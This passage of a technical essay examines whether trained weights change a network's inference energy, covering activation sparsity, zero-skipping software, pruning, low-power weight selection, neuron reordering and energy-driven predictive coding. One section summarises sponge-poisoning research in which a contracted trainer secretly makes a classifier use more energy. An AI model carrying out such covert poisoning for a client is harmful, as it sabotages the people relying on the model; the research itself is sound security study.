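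A direct test could use one layer of a trained network and a recorded set of its activations. An experimenter would measure the energy of the multiplication, shuffle the weights within the layer, and measure again with the same activations. Shuffling preserves every weight, and therefore the distribution of bit patterns, but destroys what the layer has learned, so any difference in energy would come from the learned arrangement. Replacing the weights with random numbers of the same mean and spread would show whether the distribution also matters.

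The test would have to detect small differences. Gregersen and colleagues saw power shift by up to 10 watts between virtual machines, which is about 3% of a 300-watt A100's power limit and similar to the gap between normal and uniform weights on the B300. An experimenter would need to use a single GPU, alternate between the sets of weights, and record energy per multiplication, since power readings alone could fail to show a difference on a chip that throttles.

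## Zeros in weights and activations that hardware can skip

On a GPU that multiplies zeros like any other number, a zero can save energy only by making fewer wires flip. This can lower e, the energy per operation in the counting formula used earlier. Some chips and programs skip the work that a zero makes unnecessary, which lowers N, the number of operations, and D, the number of bits moved.

Chip designers can also use gating, an option between skipping a multiplication by zero and performing it in full. A small circuit checks for a zero and, when it finds one, holds the multiplier's inputs at their old values so that nothing inside the multiplier switches. The operation still takes a clock cycle, and the chip has often already fetched the weight.

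| Treatment of a zero | Multiplier switches | Chip reads the matching weight | Uses a clock cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplication | Less than usual | Yes | Yes |
| Gating | No | Often | Yes |
| Skipping | No | No | No |

Only skipping reduces the number of operations, so it alone contradicts step 1 of the argument, the claim that architecture and precision determine the operations. When hardware skips operations, the energy depends on activation sparsity, the share of activations that are zero or close enough to treat as zero.

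### How a negative sum saves a read

The small layer worked by hand at the beginning turned the inputs 4, 1 and 5 into the sums 7 and −3. ReLU replaces −3 with zero, so the next layer receives 7 and 0. If that layer has three outputs, it has six weights, and three of them multiply the zero. A program that skips the zero can avoid reading those three weights from memory and do three multiply-adds instead of six.

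With the other weights tried there, (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 2, 1), the same inputs gave 6 and 3. Both sums are positive, so the next layer needs all six of its weights. These weights therefore cause twice as much work in the next layer as the other set, even though the architecture, precision and input are identical.

Transformers offer the same saving on a larger scale in their feed-forward blocks, which hold most of their weights. In the simplest version, each neuron i has a list of input weights k_i and a list of output weights v_i, and the block computes

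output = Σ ReLU(k_i · x) v_i

where x is the block's input. If k_i · x is negative, the neuron adds nothing to the output and the program doesn't need v_i. It does need k_i, because otherwise it can't know that the sum is negative.

Most recent language models use a gated block with three matrices, called gate, up and down. The block multiplies each neuron's gate value by its up value, and the down matrix maps the products to the outputs. When ReLU sets a neuron's gate value to zero, the program can skip that neuron's weights in the up and down matrices, but it has to compute every neuron's gate value first.

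### What 90% sparsity would save

Reading the weights of a model with 8 billion weights took an estimated 640 millijoules per token for a single user. Suppose the feed-forward blocks hold two thirds of the weights, split evenly between the three matrices, and 90% of the gate values are zero:

| Part of the model | Dense (mJ) | With skipping (mJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and other parts that stay dense | 213 | 213 |
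| Gate matrices, which the GPU reads in full to find the zeros | 142 | 142 |
| Up and down matrices | 284 | 28 |
| Total | 640 | 384 |

So 90% sparsity cuts both the energy for reading weights and the arithmetic by 40%. Running time and static energy also fall by up to 40%, since a GPU serving one user spends nearly all its time on these reads. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) likewise links energy per token to the number of bytes a model reads and the time it takes.

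The program also has to record which activations are nonzero. The list is only a few kilobytes per layer, but making it takes time. A GPU can also lose more time by fetching scattered pieces of a matrix than it saves by fetching less data.

The saving is smaller when only one kind of matrix receives many zeros. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) put ReLU into a language model with 370 million weights. The inputs to the down matrices became 87.6% zeros, but only 21.6% of the whole model's multiply-adds had a zero activation. That share was already 10.9% in the original model without ReLU, because rounding activations to 8 bits turns the smallest ones into zeros.

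Batching further reduces the saving on reads. A GPU can skip reading a neuron's weights only if the neuron is inactive for every request in the batch. If each request leaves 90% of neurons inactive, independently of the other requests, then 43% of neurons are inactive for every request in a batch of 8 (0.9^8), and 1.5% in a batch of 40. The hardware could still skip each request's multiplications by zero, if it can do so efficiently.

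### Trained transformers become sparse

About 50% of the activations in a ReLU network with random weights are zero, because the sums entering each ReLU are negative about half the time. Training raises this share a great deal. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) trained T5-Base, a language model from Google, without a sparsity term in the objective. After training, 2.7% of its feed-forward activations were nonzero, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. Larger models were sparser.

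In the first layer of a trained T5, about 93.5% of the neurons were active less than 10% of the time, but every neuron was active for some inputs, so the sparsity doesn't come from neurons that never activate.

Recent models show the same trend. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that the share of zeros in a small language model using ReLU², the square of ReLU, rose from about 50% to 82% during training. Nemotron-H-8B, a trained model with 8 billion weights, averaged 92.7% zeros.

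Training should therefore reduce the energy a network uses when the software skips zeros. In the 8-billion-weight example, an untrained network with 50% zeros would use about 498 millijoules per token to read its weights, and a trained one with 90% zeros would use about 384, or 23% less. These figures are estimates, not measurements, but if they hold, step 3 fails in this case because the network that predicts better also uses less energy.

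Step 4 fails too only if the saving comes from prediction. To test whether sparsity depends on learning anything meaningful, Li and colleagues trained an image-classifying transformer once with random labels and once with images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of activations were nonzero in every layer. In another test, they generated new random images and labels throughout training, so the network never saw the same pair twice and had nothing to learn. Some middle layers ended up with 10% to 20% nonzero activations, more than after normal training but far below the initial 50%. This network can't predict better than chance, but hardware that skips zeros would still use less energy to run it than to run an untrained one.

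Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how training begins. Let a be the activations entering the last layer, V that layer's weights, and y the correct output. With squared error, ½‖Va − y‖², the slope of the error with respect to one positive activation a_i is

v_i · (Va − y) = Σ_j a_j (v_i · v_j) − v_i · y

where v_i is the column of V that multiplies a_i. Before training, these columns are random, average to zero and have no relation to each other or to y. On average every term therefore vanishes except a_i‖v_i‖², which is positive. Lowering any active neuron's output lowers the error, whatever the data. Put less formally, an active neuron in a random network only adds noise to the output. The proof doesn't cover later training, when V is no longer independent of y, so it explains why the number of active neurons starts to fall but not where it stops.

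### Models without ReLU

Most current language models have replaced ReLU with smoother functions such as SiLU, which rarely give an exact zero. To recover the zeros, *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) put ReLU back into language models, with minimal loss of performance according to Richter and colleagues. Deja Vu, a system from the same year, uses a small trained predictor to guess which feed-forward neurons will be inactive for a token, so the program can skip computing them. This works best on ReLU models.

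TEAL, from 2024, needs neither ReLU nor retraining. It sets a threshold for each weight matrix and treats activations below it as zero. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (Wang, Shu and Lin, 2025) reports that TEAL reaches 40–50% sparsity on Llama and Mistral models with little loss of accuracy. TEAL applies to all seven large matrices in a transformer layer, including those for attention, so less of the model stays dense.

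Choosing thresholds to reach a set sparsity makes energy use depend less on the weights. TEAL does this by calibrating its thresholds for each model on sample text. Two networks of the same architecture, both set to 50% sparsity, would skip about half their weights and use about the same energy, even if one had random weights. The weights would mainly affect how much the skipping distorts the output.

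### Why scattered zeros are hard to skip

GPUs are fast because they apply the same operation to many neighbouring numbers at once. They fetch memory in contiguous blocks and run groups of threads in lockstep, so a thread that skips a zero usually has to wait for the others. In a matrix-multiplication program written for dense data, the only benefit of a scattered zero is fewer bit flips.

Compressed number formats also make zeros harder to skip. Programs for personal devices often compress weights to about 4 bits and pack 256 consecutive weights of a row into a block with shared scale factors. Each weight in the block multiplies a different activation, so the GPU can skip the block only if all 256 activations are zero. Wang and colleagues found that at 50% sparsity, a program could skip 0.2–0.3% of the weight data. Even with blocks of 4 weights, it could skip less than 10%.

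They also added a check for zeros to llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal devices. The check slowed its matrix multiplications on every GPU they tested. On Apple GPUs, the new version ran at 17–72% of the original speed because it still read nearly every block and also had to test each activation.

They solved this by packing 256 weights that multiply the same activation into each block. A zero activation then makes whole blocks unnecessary, so the program can skip about 49% of the weight data. The program also has to divide the remaining work evenly between groups of threads, since the zeros fall in different places for every token. On the two Nvidia boards, dividing the work evenly made the multiplications 74–99% faster than giving each group a fixed range of columns.

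### Measured energy

Wang and colleagues measured energy on two Macs and two of Nvidia's small Jetson boards. At 50% sparsity, Llama-3-8B with 4-bit weights used 1.8 to 2.6 times less energy per token in their program than in llama.cpp. Skipping zeros accounts for only part of this saving. On a Mac Studio, power fell from 31.4 watts to 21.8, but their program drew only 24.3 watts without skipping. The effect of skipping is clearer on the Jetson Orin Nano, where power hardly changed, so energy was roughly proportional to time. A token took 65.0 milliseconds there instead of 122.1, a factor of 1.88. Without skipping, their program was at most 1.23 times faster than llama.cpp on that board for any model, so skipping zeros contributed a factor of at least 1.5.

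Skipping also made predictions worse. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, rose by 12.6%, and the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 42.3% to 35.0%. At 25% sparsity, perplexity rose by at most 1.5% across the models tested.

The saving applies only while the model generates output, one token at a time, because the program doesn't skip zeros when it processes the prompt. On an iPhone at 50% sparsity, a request with a 128-token prompt and 64 tokens of output ran 1.47 times faster, but only 1.06 times faster when the prompt was 4,096 tokens.

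Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, tackled the harder case of large batches on Nvidia's H100. They trained gated ReLU models with 0.5 to 2 billion weights and added to the training objective an L1 penalty proportional to the average size of the feed-forward activations. With this penalty, an average token activated only 24 to 39 of the 5,632 neurons in a block. They wrote GPU programs that compute the gate, list the active neurons and use only those neurons' weights in the other two matrices.

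| Model and hardware | Active share | Energy per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, H100 | 0.7% of neurons | 12% lower | 40.4%, unchanged |
| 1 billion weights, H100 | Below 1% of neurons | 15% lower | 44.6% to 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion weights, H100 | 0.5% of neurons | 15% lower | 46.4% to 46.2% |
| 2 billion weights, H100 | 0.4% of neurons | 17% lower | 49.1% to 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, Macs and Jetsons | 50% of each layer's weights | 44–62% lower | Perplexity 12.6% higher |

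On the H100, the energy savings were much smaller, even though there were far more zeros. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, the up and down matrices hold about 42% of the weights, so skipping nearly all of them should remove roughly 40% of the multiply-adds, but energy fell by only 15%. The program for the active neurons can't use the GPU's tensor cores, which perform dense multiplications much more efficiently, so each remaining operation takes more energy. Avoiding memory reads, the main saving on a laptop, also matters less in a large batch.

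Cetin and colleagues also measured energy use on ordinary dense software, where nothing skips the zeros. Without the penalty, their ReLU model had 911 active neurons per block, so 84% of the activations were zero. It used 5.77 millijoules per token. The same architecture with SiLU had no zeros and used 5.82 millijoules, less than 1% more. This gap could be noise, since two measurements of another model in the paper differ by about 4%. Zeros reduced power in many of the matrix tests described earlier, but here they enter only one of a layer's seven large multiplications.

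Energy savings can be much larger on hardware designed around zeros, at least on paper. Loihi 2, an experimental chip from Intel, sends messages between its cores only for nonzero activations. Richter and colleagues trained a threshold for each matrix in their 370-million-weight model until a zero activation removed 80% of the multiply-adds. They then projected that energy per token would fall from a measured 405 millijoules to 75. The projection divides by the remaining 20% of the work and adds a small gain from sending fewer messages:

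1/0.20 × 1/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.67) ≈ 5.4

The sparse model wasn't run on the chip, so the result depends on the assumption that time and energy fall in proportion to the work. The sparse model's average score on language tests fell from 41.9% to 39.7%.

### Zeros in the weights

Weights can also be zero, and these zeros stay in the same places for every input. Engineers create them by pruning, which removes weights that have little effect on the output. Yang, Chen and Sze (2016), in *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning*, used estimated energy use to choose where to prune. Their method starts with the layer that uses the most energy, because layers pruned later tolerate less pruning. In each layer, it removes the smallest weights, restores those whose absence causes the largest errors in the layer's output, and adjusts the rest to compensate. After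 pruning every layer, it trains the whole network further.

According to the estimate, this cut the energy of AlexNet, an image classifier, by a factor of 3.7, and that of the more compact GoogLeNet by 1.6. Both lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, measured by whether the correct answer was among the network's top five guesses. In an article on the website of I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, Sze says the estimation tool works from a network's architecture and "the value of its weights". This doesn't directly contradict step 3, because the tool assumes a machine that skips zeros. Whenever a weight or an activation is zero, the estimate leaves out both the multiplication and all its memory accesses. The same pruned network would save much less energy on a chip that multiplies zeros.

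Scattered zeros in the weights also require a record of their positions. A simple record uses one bit per weight to mark whether it is zero. If half of a matrix's 16-bit weights are zero, average storage falls from 16 bits per weight to 9 (8 for the values and 1 for the record), a saving of 44%. With 4-bit weights, it falls only from 4 bits to 3, a saving of 25%. *UnionSparse* (2026) compresses this kind of record for small GPUs and concludes that speed depends both on how many weights are removed and on how efficiently a program can locate the rest.

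Structured sparsity avoids most of this overhead by restricting where the zeros can go. Recent Nvidia GPUs support a pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and their tensor cores skip the zeros. In theory this doubles the speed of multiplication. *SlideSparse* (2026) measured smaller gains on an A100, where language models with 8-bit weights generated 1.05 to 1.25 times as many tokens per second. These speedups don't show how much energy the pattern saves.

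A fixed pattern also removes most of the weights' influence on the amount of work. Every matrix in the 2:4 format needs the same number of operations, whichever weights are kept. Choosing the format is therefore more like choosing a precision, and step 1 holds again once an engineer has made that choice.

### Sparsity and prediction

The experiments of Cetin and colleagues include a close test of step 3. They trained two versions of their 1.5-billion-weight model with different schedules for the penalty, and ran both with software that skips zeros on the same type of GPU:

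| | Constant penalty | Penalty introduced later |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons per block | 29 | 108 |
| Prediction error (cross-entropy) | 2.297 | 2.293 |
| Average test accuracy | 46.2% | 45.9% |
| Energy per token (mJ) | 5.07 | 5.76 |

The two networks have the same architecture, precision and software and predict almost equally well, but one uses 12% less energy, so step 3 is false for this system. The network with 108 active neurons is still 98% sparse, yet it saves practically no energy compared with dense software, which used 5.77 millijoules for the model trained without a penalty.

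That unpenalised model also had the lowest prediction error of the three, at 2.255. A stronger penalty than the one in the table cut energy to 4.75 millijoules but lowered accuracy to 44.8%. The strongest penalty left less than one active neuron per block on average and made predictions clearly worse. Richter and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off: more zeros save more energy but reduce accuracy somewhat. So among trained networks of one architecture, those that predict best tend to use slightly more energy on hardware that skips zeros.

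One exception is an image classifier that Li and colleagues forced to keep only the 128 largest activations in each feed-forward block. Its accuracy was practically unchanged (74.83% instead of 74.85%). When 80% of the training labels were random, it reached 30.8% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for the ordinary network. Limiting the number of active neurons seems to make it harder to memorise wrong labels. Such a limit could both help prediction and save energy, though in this experiment the researchers imposed it and it did not result from pressure to save energy.

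Sparsity also levels off earlier in training than prediction does. In the models of Cetin and colleagues, the number of active neurons settled after about 1,000 training steps. The 1.5-billion-weight model then trained for another 29,000 steps, and language models normally keep getting better at predicting text over that period.

Within a single sparse network, however, energy use is somewhat related to how predictable the text is. Cetin and colleagues found the fewest active neurons for tokens that make the next one easy to guess, such as fragments of common web addresses or "doesn", which is usually followed by "'t". Tokens that carried more information, such as "Vermont" or "formaldehyde", activated more neurons. This is probably because the penalty increases with every active neuron, which favours using neurons where they reduce the error most. Predictable text may therefore take less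 energy to process, but this comparison is between inputs to one network, so it doesn't show that a better predictor uses less energy than a worse one.

The theorem of Still and colleagues can't explain these savings either. Sparsity saved about 0.9 millijoules per token in the 1.5-billion-weight model, more than 10^16 times the most energy that nonpredictive memory of one token could account for.

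## Experiments that adjust weights to change energy use

Two networks that differ in energy use usually differ in something besides their weights, such as their training. Deliberately changing the weights while keeping the architecture and precision fixed tests cause and effect more directly. Engineers have done this to reduce the energy used in inference, and security researchers have done it to increase that energy. A group of neuroscientists also trained networks only to minimise a simulated energy cost, and the networks learned to predict their input. That result is the strongest evidence against step 4 of the argument.

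### Weights that flip fewer wires

Some systolic arrays keep each weight inside a multiply-add unit for many cycles while activations stream past it. The weight's bits don't flip during that time, but the weight still affects how many wires inside the multiplier flip when the activation changes. For example, multiplying by 4 in binary only moves the bits two places to the left (5 is 101 and 20 is 10100), while multiplying by 11 requires addition, which involves more of the circuit.

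In *PowerPruning*, Petri, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated one of these units with each possible 8-bit weight and a realistic stream of activations. The unit drew an average of 1,066 microwatts with a weight of −105, 596 with a weight of −2, and by far the least with a weight of zero. They then retrained image classifiers to use only low-power values, 32 of them in the smaller networks. *Layer-wise Weight Selection for Power-Efficient Neural Network Acceleration* refines the method by estimating power separately for each layer and checking how much accuracy the network loses without each value. The refined method needs only 16 values per layer.

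| Network | PowerPruning: power | PowerPruning: accuracy | Layer-wise selection: energy | Layer-wise selection: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 46.0% lower | 80.7% to 78.4% | 53.3% lower | 78.9% to 77.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 50.9% lower | 91.9% to 88.9% | 58.6% lower | 92.5% to 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 45.3% lower | 79.9% to 78.4% | 50.5% lower | 81.7% to 79.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0-Lite | 29.8% lower | 74.4% to 72.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

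All the savings come from simulations of an array of 64 by 64 units and include the effect of pruning, which turns many weights into zeros. PowerPruning also lowers the supply voltage, because the selected weights let signals settle sooner. The effect of choosing weight values is clearest for ResNet-50. Petri and colleagues restricted its weights to 36 values and cut power by 22.8% with a negligible loss of accuracy, a figure that seems to leave out the savings from pruning.

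Part of the method resembles reducing precision, since 32 different values fit into 5 bits and 16 fit into 4. But the simulated chip still processes 8-bit numbers and performs the same multiplications in the same order. Networks with the same architecture and number format can therefore differ in energy use by a factor of two on this kind of accelerator, so step 3 is wrong for it.

Every network in the table lost accuracy as its energy use fell, by 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points. A further test on ResNet-20 suggests that energy and accuracy are only loosely connected. With the 16 lowest-power values, simulated energy fell by 59.3% and accuracy dropped to 59.6%. With 16 values chosen for both power and accuracy, simulated energy fell by nearly as much, 58.6%, but accuracy was 89.4%, about 30 percentage points higher.

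Nobody seems to have measured such savings on a physical chip. TU Darmstadt's *Weight Selection for CNN Inference Energy Reduction* (2026) outlines a student project, based on PowerPruning, that also involves simulating the switching and calculating the possible saving. The effect would probably be smaller on a GPU, because each multiplier alternates between streams of work and a weight doesn't stay in place for long. Still, as Tao and colleagues note, Lucas and Juurlink measured substantial differences in the energy of GPU arithmetic in 2016, depending on the values used.

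### Weights that waste energy

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, instead adjusted weights to increase energy use. In their scenario, a company pays an outsider to train an image classifier, which the company plans to run on an accelerator that skips multiplications by zero. The outsider secretly trains the network to produce as few zero activations as possible while still giving correct answers, so the accelerator skips fewer multiplications and uses more energy.

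The table shows simulated energy as a share of what the same accelerator would use if it skipped nothing. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of objects and animals, GTSRB of German traffic signs, and CelebA of celebrities' faces.

| Network and images | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, poisoned | Energy, normal | Energy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 90.9% | 75% | 92% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 87.9% | 69% | 89% |
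| ResNet18, GTSRB | 94.7% | 92.9% | 77% | 97% |
| VGG16, GTSRB | 93.3% | 93.2% | 71% | 96% |
| ResNet18, CelebA | 76.2% | 78.1% | 67% | 98% |
| VGG16, CelebA | 77.1% | 79.7% | 63% | 98% |

In the last row, the poisoned network uses 1.57 times as much energy as the normal one. By reducing activation sparsity, the attack removes almost all the benefit of skipping zeros. The network can stay accurate because an activation just above zero adds almost nothing to the next layer's sums, but an accelerator that skips only exact zeros still has to multiply it. Cinà and colleagues also tried rewarding large activations instead of a large number of nonzero ones. Simulated energy then stayed about the same or fell, as we'd expect if only the number of zeros matters.

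On CelebA, the networks that used more energy were also more accurate. Cinà and colleagues suspect that using more neurons lets a network find a solution with smaller weights, which generalises better.

The researchers then reversed the objective and trained the poisoned networks to have more zeros. The ResNet18 for CelebA kept an accuracy of 78.0%, while its simulated energy fell from 98% to 56% of what it would use without skipping zeros. The poisoned and repaired versions thus have the same architecture and practically the same accuracy, but differ in simulated energy by a factor of 1.7. The repaired network also beat the normally trained one on accuracy and energy, though it had extra training. The repair worked less well elsewhere. VGG16 on GTSRB lost almost three percentage points of accuracy and still used 91% of the energy it would use without skipping.

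Retraining may not be necessary to get this effect. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes a later attack, SkipSponge, that directly edits the weights of a trained network. This isolates the effect of the weights better than poisoning does, because it doesn't change how the network is trained.

On a chip that multiplies zeros like other numbers, neither attack would change the number of operations, so every energy figure in the table would be 100%, apart from small differences in switching. The language models compared earlier, with and without zeros, differed in energy use by less than 1% on an H100 running dense software.

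### One function in many orders

The experiments described so far changed what the network computes, at least slightly. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes only the order of the numbers.

For example, a network might have one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The input weights of the hidden neurons are 7 and 8, and their output weights are 2 and 3. An input of 1 produces hidden activations of 7 and 8, so the output is 2×7 + 3×8 = 38. Swapping the two neurons changes the input weights to 8 and 7 and the output weights to 3 and 2, which gives 3×8 + 2×7 = 38. The two versions also produce the same output for every other input.

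Now suppose one multiplier performs the four multiplications in order, and its weight input starts at 0000:

| | Weights in order | In binary | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7, 8, 2, 3 | 0111, 1000, 0010, 0011 | 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10 |
| Swapped | 8, 7, 3, 2 | 1000, 0111, 0011, 0010 | 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7 |

For an input of 1, the activations add seven flips in either version, so the swap cuts the flips at the multiplier's inputs from 17 to 14. Even a layer with ten hidden neurons has 3.6 million possible orders, all of which compute the same function.

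The theorem of Still and colleagues gives the same minimum energy for both orders, even though their switching energy differs. Mutual information doesn't depend on where a chip stores a number, so the two versions hold the same information about the present input and the next one, and therefore have the same nonpredictive memory.

In *Improving Efficiency in Neural Network Accelerator Using Operands Hamming Distance optimization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for good orders for the neurons in trained image classifiers. They treated the search as a travelling-salesman problem in which each neuron is a city and the distance between two neurons is the number of bits in which their weights differ. Finding the shortest route takes too long for a real layer, so they always moved to the nearest remaining neuron.

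Before any reordering, close to half the bits flipped from one row of weights to the next in every layer of the two networks tested. Random bits would also flip half the time. This supports the earlier inference that loading a trained weight matrix switches about as many wires as loading a random one, at least when the weights enter the circuit row by row.

In five layers of MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, reordering the neurons reduced these flips by a factor of 1.18 to 1.53. Reordering generally helped less in layers with many inputs. All of a neuron's weights have to move together, so a swap that reduces flips in one column of the matrix may not reduce them in the others.

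The researchers got a larger reduction by dividing each layer's inputs into groups and choosing a separate order for each group. The chip then needs a lookup table of less than 2 kilobytes to add the partial results correctly, but the network's output stays the same. In simulations, the energy used for arithmetic and for moving data between arithmetic units fell by a factor of 1.49 for ResNet26. For MobileNetV2, the paper gives a factor of 1.62 in one place and 1.84 in another. Arithmetic and this data movement use 40% to 70% of the total energy in many efficient accelerators, according to Li and colleagues at Facebook, so a factor of 1.62 would lower the total by about 15% to 27%.

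A chip can also reorder the terms in a neuron's sum, because the order affects the result only through rounding. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bit Transition Reduction by Data Transmission Ordering in NoC-based DNN Accelerator*, sorted weights and inputs by how many ones they contain before sending them across an accelerator's internal network. In tests that included both random and trained weights, this reduced bit flips by up to 41% for 8-bit numbers and 32% for 32-bit ones. These counts don't include the energy used for sorting. *'1'-bit Count-based Sorting Unit to Reduce Link Power in DNN Accelerators* (2026) criticises earlier proposals for not evaluating the area and power of the added sorting circuit.

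The closest result to a measured energy saving comes from a microcontroller with an ordinary processor and an accelerator that works best on unbroken blocks of data. In *SpikeDuet*, Bhatti and Siddiqi (2026) used spiking networks, whose neurons either send a pulse or stay silent at each time step. They placed neurons that tend to fire together next to each other, so the accelerator could handle the active ones in fewer, longer blocks. In a network that classifies Braille, the average number of times the processor had to start the accelerator fell from 10.1 to 5.8 per time step. When the processor and accelerator worked in parallel, inference time fell 22%, from 85.2 to 66.1 milliseconds.

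The complete method used 0.56 millijoules per inference, compared with 0.64 on the ordinary processor alone, but Bhatti and Siddiqi did not report how much of that saving came from reordering. The time saving also comes from fewer accelerator starts, and they did not examine bit flips. Reordering did not always help, since the original order was best for their speech networks when the processors worked in parallel.

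Gregersen and colleagues proposed reordering a trained network on a GPU, but no measurement of this seems to have been published. The gain might be small. Still, the microcontroller and simulation results match the worked example in showing that energy depends on how the weights encode a function as well as on the function itself. Energy differences between encodings of the same function count against step 3 but support step 4, because selecting networks for low energy would partly just select favourable orders.

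### Learning to predict by saving energy

Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, report the clearest case of energy saving leading to prediction. Predictive coding is a theory that higher brain areas predict incoming signals and suppress the ones they expect, leaving mostly the unexpected ones. Modellers usually build the necessary connections into their networks by hand. Ali and colleagues tested whether pressure to save energy would produce these connections.

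The experiment used a recurrent network, in which the units' outputs at one moment feed back into the units at the next. It had 784 units, one for each pixel of a small image. The network saw handwritten digits in numerical order, starting at a random digit and returning to 0 after 9. This made the next digit predictable, but not the exact way it was written.

At time t, the units receive the pixel values x_t and the feedback p_t:

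p_t = W h_{t−1}

a_t = x_t + p_t

h_t = ReLU(a_t)

W contains the weights between units, the only numbers that training can change. The sum a_t is the preactivation, and h_t is the output. Training minimised the average size of the preactivations, |a_t|, over all units and time steps, with no separate term for prediction.

Consider one unit whose pixel has a brightness of 0.8:

| Feedback | Preactivation | Cost, based on preactivation | Output after ReLU |
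|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

The penalty is zero only when the feedback exactly cancels the pixel. The feedback comes from the previous time step, before the new image arrives, so the network can cancel the image only by predicting it.

The trained networks' feedback suppressed the shape of the next digit, and the suppression became more precise as a sequence went on. On average, about 17 units in each network came to carry predictions, mostly near the edges of the image, where the pixels are nearly always black. When Ali and colleagues disabled these units, the network could no longer combine information from several time steps, and its energy use stopped falling during the sequence. Disabling the same number of other units had little effect. Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment with colour photographs in a fixed order of categories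 and again found that energy use depended on a few prediction units.

The link between energy and prediction is partly built into the objective. If q is the network's prediction of the image x and the feedback is −q, the cost is |x − q|, which is the prediction error. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that there is "little to no difference" here between minimising energy and predicting the input. They consider the discovery to be that the network's units separated into some that carry predictions and others that signal errors, which the objective doesn't require.

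The result also depends heavily on which quantity is minimised. Ali and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the outputs after ReLU instead of the preactivations. As the last row of the table shows, far too much suppression still gives an output of zero, so accurate prediction is unnecessary. These networks learned broad, imprecise suppression that did not improve over the sequence. Their outputs were lower than those of the predictive networks, but their connections were so strong that their estimated total energy, which included both outputs and signals between units, was higher.

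In another comparison, the researchers penalized large weights as well as outputs. The resulting networks could have estimated energy use similar to that of the predictive ones, but they still relied on broad suppression. So even in this simulation, a network can save a similar amount of energy without predicting in detail.

Later studies have extended the idea. *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) gave a recurrent network a series of image patches, as if an eye were moving across a scene, along with information about each movement. Trained to minimise preactivation, the network learned to suppress the input it would receive next. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* (Zhang, Chitic and Bohté, 2025) used more realistic spiking neurons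 instead of units with continuous outputs.

### Do the same conditions hold on a GPU?

The result of Ali and colleagues depends on conditions that they set up deliberately. The most important is the cost, which the program calculates from the preactivations. It represents the energy a brain uses to send signals, not the electricity used by the computer that runs the simulation. On a GPU, multiplying the outputs by W takes 784 × 784, or 614,656, multiply-adds per time step both before and after training, even though the simulated cost has dropped.

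The size of an activation also has little effect on a GPU's energy use. Halving every preactivation would halve the simulated energy use, but a GPU would still flip about as many bits in its floating-point numbers. A perfect prediction would help more, because it would turn many activations into zeros, which can reduce switching. But the measurements on dense software suggest that this saving may be too small to notice.

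In the simulated network, each pixel also drove its unit with a fixed strength. Ali and colleagues chose this so that the network couldn't save energy by learning to ignore the images. Otherwise, it would have used the least energy by blocking the input, much like the system with no memory that satisfies the thermodynamic bound without using any energy. A GPU running a language model also has to process every token it receives, but predicting a token correctly doesn't reduce that work, because the chip runs the same layers whether or not the token was expected.

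Language models clearly meet one condition, predictable input, because text has many regularities. But their ordinary training doesn't penalize energy use, and adding such a penalty wouldn't necessarily encourage prediction.

The Facebook researchers tried an energy penalty that much more closely reflects how a digital chip uses energy. They added the number of bit flips between successive rows of weights to MobileNetV2's training objective, which produced weights with more similar bits. On CIFAR-10 images, the simulated energy of arithmetic and data movement between units fell by a factor of 6.6, and accuracy fell from 94.4% to 94.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, energy fell by a factor of 1.9, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.6%.

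Adjusting weights to save energy could favour prediction on other digital hardware. Intel's Loihi 2 chip, for example, sends messages between its cores only for nonzero activations. If a network on such a chip subtracted its prediction from each input and treated small remainders as zero, better predictions would leave fewer messages to send and fewer multiplications to perform. Computing the predictions would also take energy, so the network would save energy overall only if they saved more than they used.

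## Energy per answer when the weights decide how much computation runs

A GPU running a dense language model performs the same operations for every token, but the number of tokens depends on the weights. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including one that marks the end of an answer, and the program stops when it picks that token.

If the end marker had the same probability at every step, the average answer length would be one divided by that probability, or 100 tokens at 1% and 1,000 tokens at 0.1%. Changing only the weights that score the end marker can therefore make the average answer ten times as long. At the earlier estimate of 656 millijoules per token, for a model with 8 billion weights and a single user, this raises the energy per answer from 66 joules to 656, while the energy per token hardly changes.

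So step 1 of the argument can hold for each token without holding for each answer. Training may reduce the energy per answer. An untrained network that is equally likely to pick any of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary picks the end marker about once in 128,000 tokens, so it usually runs until it reaches the program's length limit. A network that stops immediately uses the least energy, but its answers are empty.

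### One architecture with two sets of weights

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often make them by training an existing model further, which changes the weights but not the architecture. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by training it on text generated by R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model.

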